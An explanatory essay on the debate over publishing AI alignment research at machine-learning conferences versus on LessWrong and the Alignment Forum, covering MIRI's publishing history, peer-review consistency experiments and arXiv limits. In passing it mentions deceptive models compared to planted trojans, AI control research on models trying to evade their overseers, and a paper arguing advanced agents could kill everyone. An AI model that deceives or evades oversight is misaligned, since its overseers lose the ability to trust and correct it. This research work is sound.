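# Where to publish AI alignment research: machine-learning venues or the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

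## Why does so much alignment research appear on forums rather than at conferences?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of it never goes to a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference or journal, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Researchers post it on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, or on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site with restricted membership that the LessWrong team runs. Some researchers object to this because the rest of the machine-learning field rarely reads forum posts and cannot easily check or cite them. Others find conferences slow and distrust the effect of academic incentives on research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing drew many people into the field, shares that distrust.

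### How one result becomes public

Suppose a researcher discovers in early June that a popular test for catching false answers from language models stops working once the models get a little extra training. She has just missed the deadline for NeurIPS, which usually takes submissions in May. The next large conference is ICLR, with a deadline in late September, so she spends the summer running more experiments and writing a nine- or ten-page paper, which she submits anonymously. Three or four other researchers, also anonymous and unpaid, each review and score it. She sees the reviews in November and answers them in a written rebuttal. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the exchange and recommends whether to accept the paper, and the decision comes in late January. If the paper is accepted, she revises it once more for the proceedings, the conference's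 permanent record, and presents a poster in April or May, close to eleven months after the discovery. About seven in ten submissions are rejected, and if hers is one of them, she can submit it to the next conference, where different reviewers assess it afresh.

Even a paper finished on deadline day waits three or four months for a conference's decision. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, said in an interview for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the wait is at least about three months, and he thought even that was far too long given the pace of frontier AI.

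On LessWrong the same researcher could write up the finding in a day or two and publish it that evening, with a short wait for a moderator if it is her first post. Readers' up and down votes add up to the post's karma, and votes from users with high karma count for more. The front page ranks posts by karma and recency, so a post finds most of its readers within a few days. Public comments can begin within hours, and a critic who spots a bad control experiment can debate it with her in the thread while both are still interested. She can correct the post at any time or write another. Once a year users also vote on which older posts have held up, but no stage of the process ends in acceptance or rejection.

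A conference assigns reviewers to nearly every paper, including dull ones and ones by unknown authors, while a forum post is reviewed only by people who choose to read it. A post that attracts five specialists may well get better criticism in a week than most conference papers get in a full review cycle, but a post can also get no criticism at all.

Most machine-learning researchers share their work before the conference. They upload a preprint, a version made public before or without peer review, to arXiv, the field's main preprint server. Moderators check that a submission looks like research and is in the right subject category, but they don't review it, and most papers appear within a few days. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to publish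 on forums than the reviewing calendar suggests, because the main delay left with arXiv is the time it takes to write a paper.

Some people are reluctant to write up their work at all. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told the publication Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) to take off within two years does not want to spend time writing.

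Workshops are one- or two-day meetings attached to a conference. They take shorter papers, review them in a few weeks and usually publish no formal proceedings, so authors can often submit the same work to a main conference later. Organisers may start a workshop because a topic has no established venue. Soder and Wei gave this reason for their 2026 ICML workshop in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*.

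### What the Alignment Forum is for

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dates from about 2015 according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. The LessWrong team announced a beta version in July 2018 and launched the full site on 29 October. Its developers, Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, said their first priority was averting catastrophe from unaligned AI, and they thought an online research hub was the best contribution they could make. They meant the site to do a journal's job from the beginning. Two decades earlier, they wrote, they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but a forum could now do peer review faster and more comprehensively. They were plainly right about speed, but more comprehensive review was only a hope, because it depended on specialists continuing to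 comment.

The founders of the Alignment Forum also had a core goal of making it easier for newcomers to start technical alignment research, partly through better introductory material (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The site opened with ordered series of posts, called sequences, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski and *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah. When the founders polled 34 early users on what they wanted to read, interest was high in both theoretical alignment research (4.4 out of 5) and machine-learning work of the kind done by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind (4.2).

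Specialists want a conversation that assumes a lot of background, and newcomers want a way to join it. The Alignment Forum's founders tried to serve both by linking the new site to LessWrong. Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. An Alignment Forum member who finds a good alignment post on LessWrong can promote it to the Alignment Forum, and its author may then join the discussion of it there. The two sites share accounts and a database but keep separate karma, so readers can see how Alignment Forum members rated a post separately from how LessWrong users as a whole rated it.

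About 50 to 100 people could post directly to the Alignment Forum both at its launch and three years later, when the team rewrote its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021). Working on alignment for a living does not qualify someone for membership. The team is likely to offer it only after several existing members are excited about the person's work, and the best way to earn an offer is to post a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong and take part in the discussions. The team sets the bar this high because members act as curators who can each promote another person's work to the whole forum. An independent board, with representatives of the major alignment organisations, oversees large decisions about the site. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit directly to the forum and wait up to a few days for a decision. By then, several hundred researchers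 had contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

The Alignment Forum also has gatekeepers, but they vet people and then let them publish what they like. Conference reviewers judge one paper at a time and are not supposed to know who wrote it. An outsider with one excellent result and no reputation ought to do better at a conference, at least if the reviewers understand the result.

### MIRI's publishing history

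The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that has worked on alignment longest, was unsure whether they would understand it. Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, at first to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that it turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

In its early years MIRI published much of its work itself. Its publication list begins with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and includes many working papers and numbered technical reports, along with book chapters and papers at small conferences on artificial general intelligence. Its first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, came out as a technical report in 2014, and Springer published it in a book in 2017. Much of the research that followed was about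 reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, are smaller than that world, and must also reason about themselves.

MIRI was publishing in peer-reviewed venues at this stage. Of the twelve entries under 2016 in MIRI's list, two were papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, three were at a workshop at the AAAI conference, two appeared in logic journals and five stayed preprints or technical reports. But from 2001 to 2025, the list has only one paper in the main proceedings of the mainstream machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann in 2018.

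*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, suggests why so much alignment research appears on forums. A mathematician can be 80 per cent sure of a theorem that nobody has proved. Standard probability theory can't represent this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Garrabrant and his colleagues imagined a stock for every logical statement, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. They treated the stock's price on a given day as the reasoner's probability for the statement that day, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. According to the summary in MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, the prices meet the "logical induction criterion" if, very roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (a feasible number of steps) and risks a finite amount can earn unbounded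 profits. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion.

"Logical Induction" proves a striking theorem, but it has no benchmark score and no engineering use. MIRI put it on arXiv and released an abridged version as a technical report. In 2017 its five authors presented a paper on the same problem at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, where papers are peer reviewed more by logicians, philosophers and economists than by people who train neural networks.

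Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in a footnote to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that he knew of no AI venue where researchers could report that they used to be confused about something and were now a little less confused. Part of the problem, he thought, is that the new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated, so it doesn't look like much of a research result. People outside MIRI have a similar impression. The founders of a new journal for the field wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that they chose to start with conceptual and theoretical work because researchers commonly report that the conference cycle serves it badly. These accounts are weaker evidence than a count of good papers turned away would be, but they help explain why conceptual research in particular collects on forums.

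The main news in the 2018 update was that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Soares gave several reasons, including that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time away from having better ones. He compared MIRI's current work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

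Soares also worried that insights about alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries are safe to publish, such as interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that will never speed up matrix multiplication, but others may resemble probability theory, which became part of the basis for modern image classifiers. Since nobody can tell beforehand which kind a new idea will be, MIRI preferred to delay publication, possibly for a very long time. Its researchers had also found that they brainstormed more freely in closed retreats, where they did not have to consider whether each idea was dangerous before exploring it. He expected that the policy would lose MIRI feedback, recruits and donations, and make it harder to collaborate with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems.

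All this appeared less than four weeks after the Alignment Forum opened with a series by two MIRI researchers. MIRI had cut back on publishing anywhere, and the work it still chose to share went to the forum.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders cannot settle this, or judge how much the secrecy contributed to the failure, because they have never seen most of the work. The public research that MIRI found most interesting that year was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling agents, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. Both appeared as sequences of forum posts, and a paper on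 Cartesian frames followed on arXiv in 2021.

The list of publications then has nothing for 2022 or 2023. Bourgon explained in the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that MIRI no longer expected technical work to succeed in time and would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Garrabrant's team left in mid-2024 to work independently. MIRI now writes for governments and the public. It produces policy memos, op-eds, a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and AI StopWatch, a daily news commentary that MIRI introduced in *Announcing* (2026).

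MIRI is also writing papers again. Its *Summary* (2026) describes six papers for Soder and Wei's ICML workshop, on subjects such as how inspectors could detect hidden AI training from a chip's power and memory use. Naci Cankaya's paper, on reproducing an AI system's outputs exactly so that an auditor can verify them, won a best paper award. MIRI could find no AI venue for its theory, but it has found one for its governance research. It could have done so without changing its opinion of academia, because these papers have methods and measurements that a machine-learning reviewer knows how to judge. Their intended readers also include officials, who may want some sign that someone outside MIRI has checked the work.

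### Who the dispute is about

In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who has urged forum writers to publish in ML venues, divided the people working on AI safety into three communities: academics, staff at the industry labs that build large models, and everyone else. LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and effective altruism make up a big part of the third group. He was unsure where newer organisations such as Conjecture and Redwood Research belonged, but put them in the third group for the moment.

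Academics write papers because they need them for their degrees and jobs. Lab staff need their employers' approval to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting some projects. Independent researchers and small non-profits don't face either pressure to the same degree. Their donors very often have ties to effective altruism and are used to reading forum posts, as are the colleagues whose opinion matters most to them. They lose little personally by skipping conferences, and the debate over where to publish is mostly about their choice.

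## Does forum-only publication keep alignment research from people who could use it?

Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, explained in the Alignment Newsletter why he and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for the whole machine-learning field. The paper lists problems that would leave AI systems unsafe if nobody solved them. He thought solving them all would take thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism community had, and proposed that more than a third of all machine-learning researchers work on safety. He also expected safety to improve through a rapid build-up of small gains, and a few people worried about human extinction could not produce enough of them.

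Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote with those readers in mind. They left out the term "AGI", which he thought would put off most academics, and at most hinted at human extinction. He hoped to win people over with interesting problems and to make safety work a source of prestige, which in machine learning comes largely from conference papers.

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave, developed these ideas into a programme called Pragmatic AI Safety, which they published as a series of forum posts. They called conferences and citations "broken" but pointed out that the field using them had learned to predict how proteins fold, beat people at poker and generate art. No other community had a better record on technical AI problems, they argued, so safety researchers should copy seven of its habits:

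- Break long-term goals into small, simplified problems that experiments can address.
- Pick subproblems that many people can work on together and improve step by step.
- Measure contributions objectively.
- Spread the field's effort over a portfolio of priorities.
- Make researchers convince anonymous reviewers that their work has value.
- Keep a competitive, no-nonsense culture.
- Make success depend on a long research record.

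Only the habit of convincing anonymous reviewers really needs an ML venue. Most of the others concern what to work on and how to judge it, and they suit problems where progress can be scored, such as detecting unusual inputs or resisting inputs designed to fool a model. They are less useful for the kind of theory that MIRI did. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that work had made little progress and could not absorb many more researchers, though they presented their programme as a complement to it.

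Hendrycks and Woodside shared MIRI's worry that safety research might help people build more powerful AI, and a bigger audience makes that worry more pressing. MIRI had responded with secrecy. They wanted researchers to publish, but to show with measurements that a safety method does not also raise a system's general abilities.

One reader, who had moved from academia to industry, thought academic competition deserved more criticism because it can lead people to hide their work until they have something impressive and then leave out the dead ends. Established professors can also use reviews and grant decisions to hold back a new approach until they retire, and the reader doubted that AI safety could wait decades.

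### What Krueger heard

Krueger's 2023 post is a stylised account of several conversations with safety researchers outside universities and the big labs. He told them to write up their work properly and try to publish it in ML venues. They replied that this took a lot of effort, and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger said they were failing to reach people they didn't know who had useful expertise, at a time when ML researchers were becoming more interested in safety. They said they didn't know how to write ML papers. He suggested they learn or hire someone to help, and they answered that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

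Krueger concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can find, follow and judge. He had also said in an earlier interview that he doubted technical work alone would ever make AI safe enough. He expected that people would at some point have to agree not to develop or deploy certain systems, which would require broad support in academia and beyond. If he is right, a paper can be useful by persuading machine-learning researchers that the problem is real, even if none of them builds on it.

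He also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing protects a researcher's work from competition, because newcomers to the topic have to talk to the researcher and nobody more skilled turns up to criticise the work or make it obsolete. In a footnote he said he was only asking what the incentives were, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

Commenters were not convinced. One wrote that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. Another thought forum writers were more exposed, because someone else could turn their ideas into a paper and get the credit. A simpler explanation in the comments was that academic writing is boring and frustrating, so people exaggerate its downsides. That seems more likely than the moat explanation, and it fits the excuses Krueger reported.

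### Did safety researchers reinvent existing work?

Krueger's case depends on outsiders knowing things that safety researchers don't. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Stephen Casper of MIT, in part V of his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (2023), a series of forum posts about research on how neural networks work inside. He complained that people in the safety community advised junior researchers to start projects rather than read much of the literature. He had co-written a survey of the field, and only four of its 21 subsections on methods drew substantially on the safety community's work.

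His longest example is about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in an image classifier may react to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which makes it hard to say what the neuron represents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called this mixing "entanglement" in 2012, and many papers on how to undo it followed. Chris Olah and colleagues, whose work shaped interpretability in the safety community, described such neurons again in 2017 and 2020. They called them "polysemantic" and also used the word "superposition", although Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used very similar terms in 2016 for words with several meanings.

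The new vocabulary caught on among safety researchers, and Casper thought it had left two groups working on one problem under different names. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained a network in which neurons in the same layer compete to be active, so that each would represent fewer things. Casper said this was an old remedy that even AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had used in some form, and that their paper barely discussed earlier work like it. He acknowledged that Olah's group had known about the entanglement research and covered related work much better in a later paper.

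Casper listed several other overlaps:

- Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned, resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification. Textbooks on program synthesis already explain why it is so hard to scale up.
- Detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data.
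- A method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding out from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true is a form of probing, and their paper cited little of the earlier research on probing.

One reader added the example of work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on testing whether a simple causal model explains a network. It looked similar to causal scrubbing, a method from the safety community. Another reader said that the Alignment Forum's knowledge of causality went no further than a textbook Judea Pearl published in the late 2000s.

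Others thought Casper had overstated his case. One strongly downvoted the post because reinventing and reframing ideas can be useful in itself. Another thought the link to program synthesis was possible but far from obvious, and called "reinventing" much too strong a word. A third argued that deception is a much vaguer category than a trojan, since it depends on how a model reasons and may not produce strikingly different behaviour.

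Casper gives good evidence that safety researchers renamed ideas and cited too little, at least on entanglement. He is less convincing that this did harm, because he does not identify a failed project that more reading would have prevented. Publishing on forums was also not the main cause. Olah's two papers came out in Distill, an online machine-learning journal, and ICLR accepted the one by Burns and colleagues. Causal scrubbing did appear on the Alignment Forum, but sending more work to ML venues would not by itself make researchers read more widely.

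### Who reads a blog post?

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes conversations Hobbhahn had as a student in Tübingen, mostly with other PhD students. The academics were more open to his concerns than he had expected. Several pointed him to research on interpretability and robustness that he didn't know, and he concluded that safety researchers sometimes redo work that already exists.

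The PhD students and postdocs he wrote to tended not to take blog posts seriously, but they did take papers seriously, even arXiv preprints. However, one of the three texts he found most useful to send was an Alignment Forum series, *AGI safety from first principles*. Even people who agreed with him rarely changed their research, and some preferred to describe their existing projects as safety work.

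Hobbhahn relied on memory and on people who had agreed to talk to him, and he had met only a handful of professors. Still, he described how academics react to a link, which is the subject of the argument about legibility. His later impatience with conferences is compatible with this, since a preprint lets him reach serious readers without waiting for a conference.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, gave the fullest reply to Krueger. He distinguished figuring things out, explaining them to people already worried about AI catastrophe, and explaining them to the machine-learning field. He said all three were worth some effort, but he leaned towards thinking that the community already spent too much on the third. He argued that academics such as Krueger constantly explain ideas to the field, and that good ideas will spread through them. For some projects, he said,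 getting a paper into a conference would at least halve the time for the other two activities, and the loss would be greater still if it changed what people chose to study.

Byrnes compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time working with other modellers on better models, using their own jargon. He also said forum posts can be accessible, because anyone who can write an ML paper can write a post free of community jargon in far less time. He thought such a post had a comparable chance of reaching machine-learning people, since many conference papers get few readers.

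Byrnes's own experience supports this up to a point. After two years of full-time alignment work, he had published no peer-reviewed papers on it, yet he believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the time writing papers. Sometimes he read a neuroscience paper closely and talked to its author, who told him he might be the first to read it that closely apart from close collaborators and the referees. But someone else in the discussion pointed out that Byrnes is unusually active in approaching people and has a PhD. A newcomer with neither advantage may need a paper to get a hearing.

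Other commenters had seen posts fail to win over machine-learning researchers. One had shown forum articles to people in the field, who said that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason, or that they couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to judge it. A mainstream machine-learning researcher with an academic background found LessWrong research even harder to follow than academic papers. These readers were responding to existing posts, though Byrnes may be right that a post can be as clear as a paper.

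David Manheim, who writes for both forums and journals, thought Byrnes was making the wrong calculation, because the author does the work of publishing while other people get most of the benefit. Authors who consider only their own effort will therefore publish too little. He also suspected that many forum writers had never learned to write a paper, so they couldn't judge whether it was worth the effort. This is a good argument for funders to pay for write-ups. Krueger's plan to make grants conditional on write-ups goes further, and would do the most harm to the early theoretical work that Byrnes wanted to protect.

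Krueger's critics and supporters disagreed less about posting papers to arXiv. Byrnes thought a preprint was sometimes a great choice for someone who wants a citable paper, because it takes much less time than peer review. Manheim also endorsed starting with arXiv, though he regretted losing reviewers' comments.

### What it takes to move a post to arXiv

A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum urged researchers to put more of their work on arXiv, and its author estimated that submitting could take less than an hour if the post already looked like a paper. The replies included the hours spent on one actual paper. It began as a post by Issa Rice on why people work on MIRI's kind of theory, which took perhaps 20 hours to write up, not counting most of the reading and thinking behind it. Turning it into a paper took Rice another 89 hours, by Rice's own log. Manheim, the co-author, added between 20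 and 60 hours and put the total nearer 150, or almost four working weeks.

Much of that time improved the paper. Manheim said the extra writing, figures and citations were valuable, but changing to a more scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagram software were not. He and others had earlier spent about a hundred hours extending and polishing a post by Scott Garrabrant into a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. By 2022, other papers had cited the Goodhart paper more than 50 times.

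Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, studied "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. He worked out the method that a network had learned for a kind of addition. When he submitted a PDF of his post to arXiv, the moderators rejected it as a blog post. He then paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine-learning papers use, and the moderators rejected that version too. A reworked paper with four co-authors later appeared on arXiv and at the ICLR conference in 2023.

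Byrnes paid for a PDF version of his introductory series on brain-like AI, but arXiv's moderators rejected it too, so he put it on OSF, another public repository. He could not tell whether the problem was the layout, the casual tone or the unusual mix of subjects. Another commenter advised against submitting anything that had taken less than about 300 hours, and suggested sending philosophical pieces to arXiv's section on computers and society.

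That section is part of computer science, where arXiv has since tightened its rules. *Attention Authors* (2025), an arXiv notice, requires review articles and position papers to be accepted by a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. Moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media, and language models had made them easy to produce. Formally, arXiv was enforcing an old policy more strictly, but it had previously made exceptions for articles of academic interest by known researchers.

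The rule does not affect papers with new experiments or theorems. But much conceptual alignment research consists of arguments about what might go wrong, and moderators could easily class such work as a position paper, which must pass peer review first. That would rule out the quick compromise that Byrnes and Manheim had both accepted.

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each person to two submissions per calendar month across all subjects, as theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics social network Mathstodon, explained. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributed part of the increase to AI tools that speed up research and called the limit a stopgap while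 arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Few alignment researchers finish more than two papers a month, so the cap matters mainly when submissions are rejected. Nanda's two rejections would have used up his allowance if they had come in the same month. One idea from the discussion of Krueger's post was to make it someone's job to convert and submit the best forum research. Under the cap, that person could still do the converting, but most authors would have to submit the results themselves. AI tools have presumably made the formatting much easier since Manheim complained about it. But they have made it easier for everyone else too, and moderators now have less time to notice that an odd-looking submission is good.

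### How far the gap has narrowed

Academic interest in safety has grown a great deal since Krueger's post. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the subject was now "super, super hot" in computer science departments and that academia had no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post noticed many more submissions about extreme risks from AI in a recent round of conference reviewing. A yearly count of alignment papers at the main conferences would be better evidence, since interest in a topic does not show where people publish.

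Some researchers still make the old complaint. Transformer also reported that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, were frustrated by newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who ignored academic venues and rediscovered existing methods.

Interpretability is also where the two sides have worked together most visibly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Harvard, MIT and King's College London. Casper and Nanda are both among them. The paper came out as a preprint in January 2025, so people could read and cite it eight months before the peer-reviewed journal TMLR published it in September.

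However, a paper about a field's open problems is close to a review article. If Sharkey and colleagues had finished theirs a year later, arXiv might well have made them wait for TMLR's decision before posting it.

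## Does peer review improve alignment research or push it off course?

Byrnes worried that writing for conferences could change what alignment researchers study, and many forum writers share this fear. They argue that young researchers need accepted papers to get jobs, and that reviewers most readily accept measurable improvements on current systems, so researchers pick problems that will yield one within months. In their view, that leaves few people to study how to control systems much more capable than humans, which nobody can experiment on yet.

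In *Throwback Thursday*, which is not about alignment, the machine-learning professor Raffel (2026) gives good evidence for the early steps. In his first year on a graduate admissions committee, many applicants already had several papers at top conferences. Supervisors are tempted to choose such students because they can start publishing at once. At Google Brain, where he used to work, managers sent round an email after each conference's decisions saying how many of the group's papers had been accepted. The standard ranking of computer science departments counts only accepted papers.

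Raffel also wrote that reviewers have more papers than they can read properly, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as checking whether a method beats the best previous score or whether the algorithm looks fancy enough. He concluded that an author's best strategy is to write many middling papers and resubmit each one until it is accepted by luck. By that standard, spending three years on a hard problem and writing one paper about it is a poor strategy, in alignment or any other field.

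### Three versions of the complaint

Yudkowsky made a harsher argument about AI safety in MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that almost everyone in the field was there to work on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. If that got them funded, they had no reason to try something harder and fail. He also thought the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, so an extra billion dollars would mostly buy noise.

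His 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* explains how a whole profession can end up like this without anybody wanting it. The people who make decisions may gain nothing by making them well, or may be unable to find out what others know. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can leave on their own. Conference publishing looks like the last case. A student who stops submitting papers loses job offers, and a professor who ignores publication lists when hiring has to find time to read the applicants' work.

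John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described how he worked in a 2021 guide for people who wanted to do the same. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year, spent about a day on each grant application and published most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He valued choosing his own research agenda because alignment researchers had not yet agreed on the right questions or methods.

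Three years later Wentworth wrote a gloomy post-mortem of the field. He compared alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that working on easy problems had spread because people who did it had something to show, while those who tried the hard problems mostly got stuck.

This is a serious criticism, but the problem is hard to blame on peer review. Many of the people Wentworth had in mind never needed a conference paper, and Yudkowsky's complaint was as much about funding as about publishing. Researchers who leave academia no longer have to please reviewers, but forums have their own incentives. One LessWrong commenter warned that a fast-growing field without agreed standards rewards people for publishing quickly, inventing terminology, using mathematics to impress and winning the approval of insiders.

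Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued publicly in 2025 that industrial laboratories, companies and people working on their own had contributed much more to recent progress than universities. He thought people could learn most of the skills taught in a four-year PhD in about one year on a good research team. Machine learning, he said, had never had a natural place for most alignment work, including research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers. An outsider who submits to a journal typically hears nothing for six months and then gets a confused rejection.

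Esben Kran, a founder of the AI safety organisation Apart Research, replied that machine learning was more forgiving than this and often gave feedback within a month. He suspected that papers on extreme risks had failed because their authors chose the wrong venues, ignored existing work or hadn't written good enough papers. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Oxford, offered as a counterexample a peer-reviewed paper he had published, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI agents would, under certain conditions, probably kill everyone. It appeared in a magazine backed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional bodies. So reviewers sometimes accept such work, though we can't tell from a few acceptances how much they turn away.

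### Two committees, one paper

Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to have to convince anonymous reviewers. The benefit depends on whether reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, which NeurIPS has tested twice.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were in charge of the conference's programme, split the reviewers into two committees and gave about a tenth of the submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 per cent. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers in all, so it refused about half of the papers that the other one accepted. (People often quote 57 per cent instead, but that figure assumes the lower acceptance rate the organisers had aimed for.)

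Two committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have done worse, disagreeing on about 39 per cent of submissions and each rejecting roughly three-quarters of the other's choices. The reviewers were picking up something about quality, but an author could still reasonably treat a single rejection as weak evidence.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when the conference was more than five times as large. The two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and again each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Decisions were fairly random both times, and the conference's growth had not made them noticeably more so.

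Raffel guesses that any competent committee would reject the clearly bad papers, accept the outstanding ones, and decide the rest more or less at random. The 2021 results suggest that committees agree less about outstanding papers than he thought. Each committee recommended about two dozen papers for a spotlight, an honour for especially good work, and the other committee rejected more than half of them. Cortes and Lawrence later found that, among the papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores did not predict how often other researchers cited a paper. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

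These experiments measure how often two committees disagree, which does not test the forum writers' main charge. Two committees could agree perfectly because both prefer benchmark results to theory. Randomness in acceptance decisions may even weaken the pull towards fashionable topics, since fashionable papers can easily be rejected too. But it also rewards people who submit often, which puts slow work at a disadvantage. The experiments also used ordinary machine-learning submissions, and reviewers may well disagree more about conceptual alignment research, because fewer of them know the subject.

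### More papers, newer reviewers and AI

Conferences have grown a lot since the second experiment. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 21,575 in 2025. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), AAAI received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people over the same year.

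AAAI therefore had more committee members per paper than before, but at least two-thirds of them had not served the previous year. Experienced reviewers are scarce. Graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, and a student who has never reviewed for a large conference may get a theoretical paper on a subject few people know well.

More than half of the researchers in a recent survey cited by Verma said they used AI when reviewing. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21 per cent of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Such detectors make mistakes, and the company has a commercial interest in the result, but even half that share would be about 8,000 reviews.

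AAAI openly used OpenAI's GPT-5 in an automated system that wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions on improving a paper. About half of the committee members and chairs who answered agreed that the AI had found problems that people would have missed, and one in seven said it had changed their opinion of a paper. Respondents also complained that the AI overemphasized small flaws.

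Verma, an information scientist, got much worse results when he asked models to decide which papers to accept. He gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on language technology and the conference's instructions for reviewers. Four models accepted almost everything, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. Verma did not tell the models what share to accept, and newer models may be stricter. Still, his results are compatible with AAAI's, because a model can be good at finding a mistake in a proof and bad at deciding whether the paper should be accepted.

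Some academics have given up on conference peer review. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who joined the 2025 argument, had stopped advising people to submit to conferences after several bad experiences. He expected AI to review better than the average person within a year or two. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor who defends peer review, agreed that the system had "crumbled", but he wanted to keep anonymous criticism and the idea of a shared body of work that meets a minimum standard.

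### Do forum comments do the same job?

LessWrong's annual vote on older posts is the closest thing the forums have to formal review. Habryka tried to use it as a review process for alignment research when users were assessing posts from 2021. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts, and he asked researchers to review the ten leaders of an early vote in depth, since others might build on them. He had hesitated to create anything more official, partly because researchers disagreed about what good alignment work looked like.

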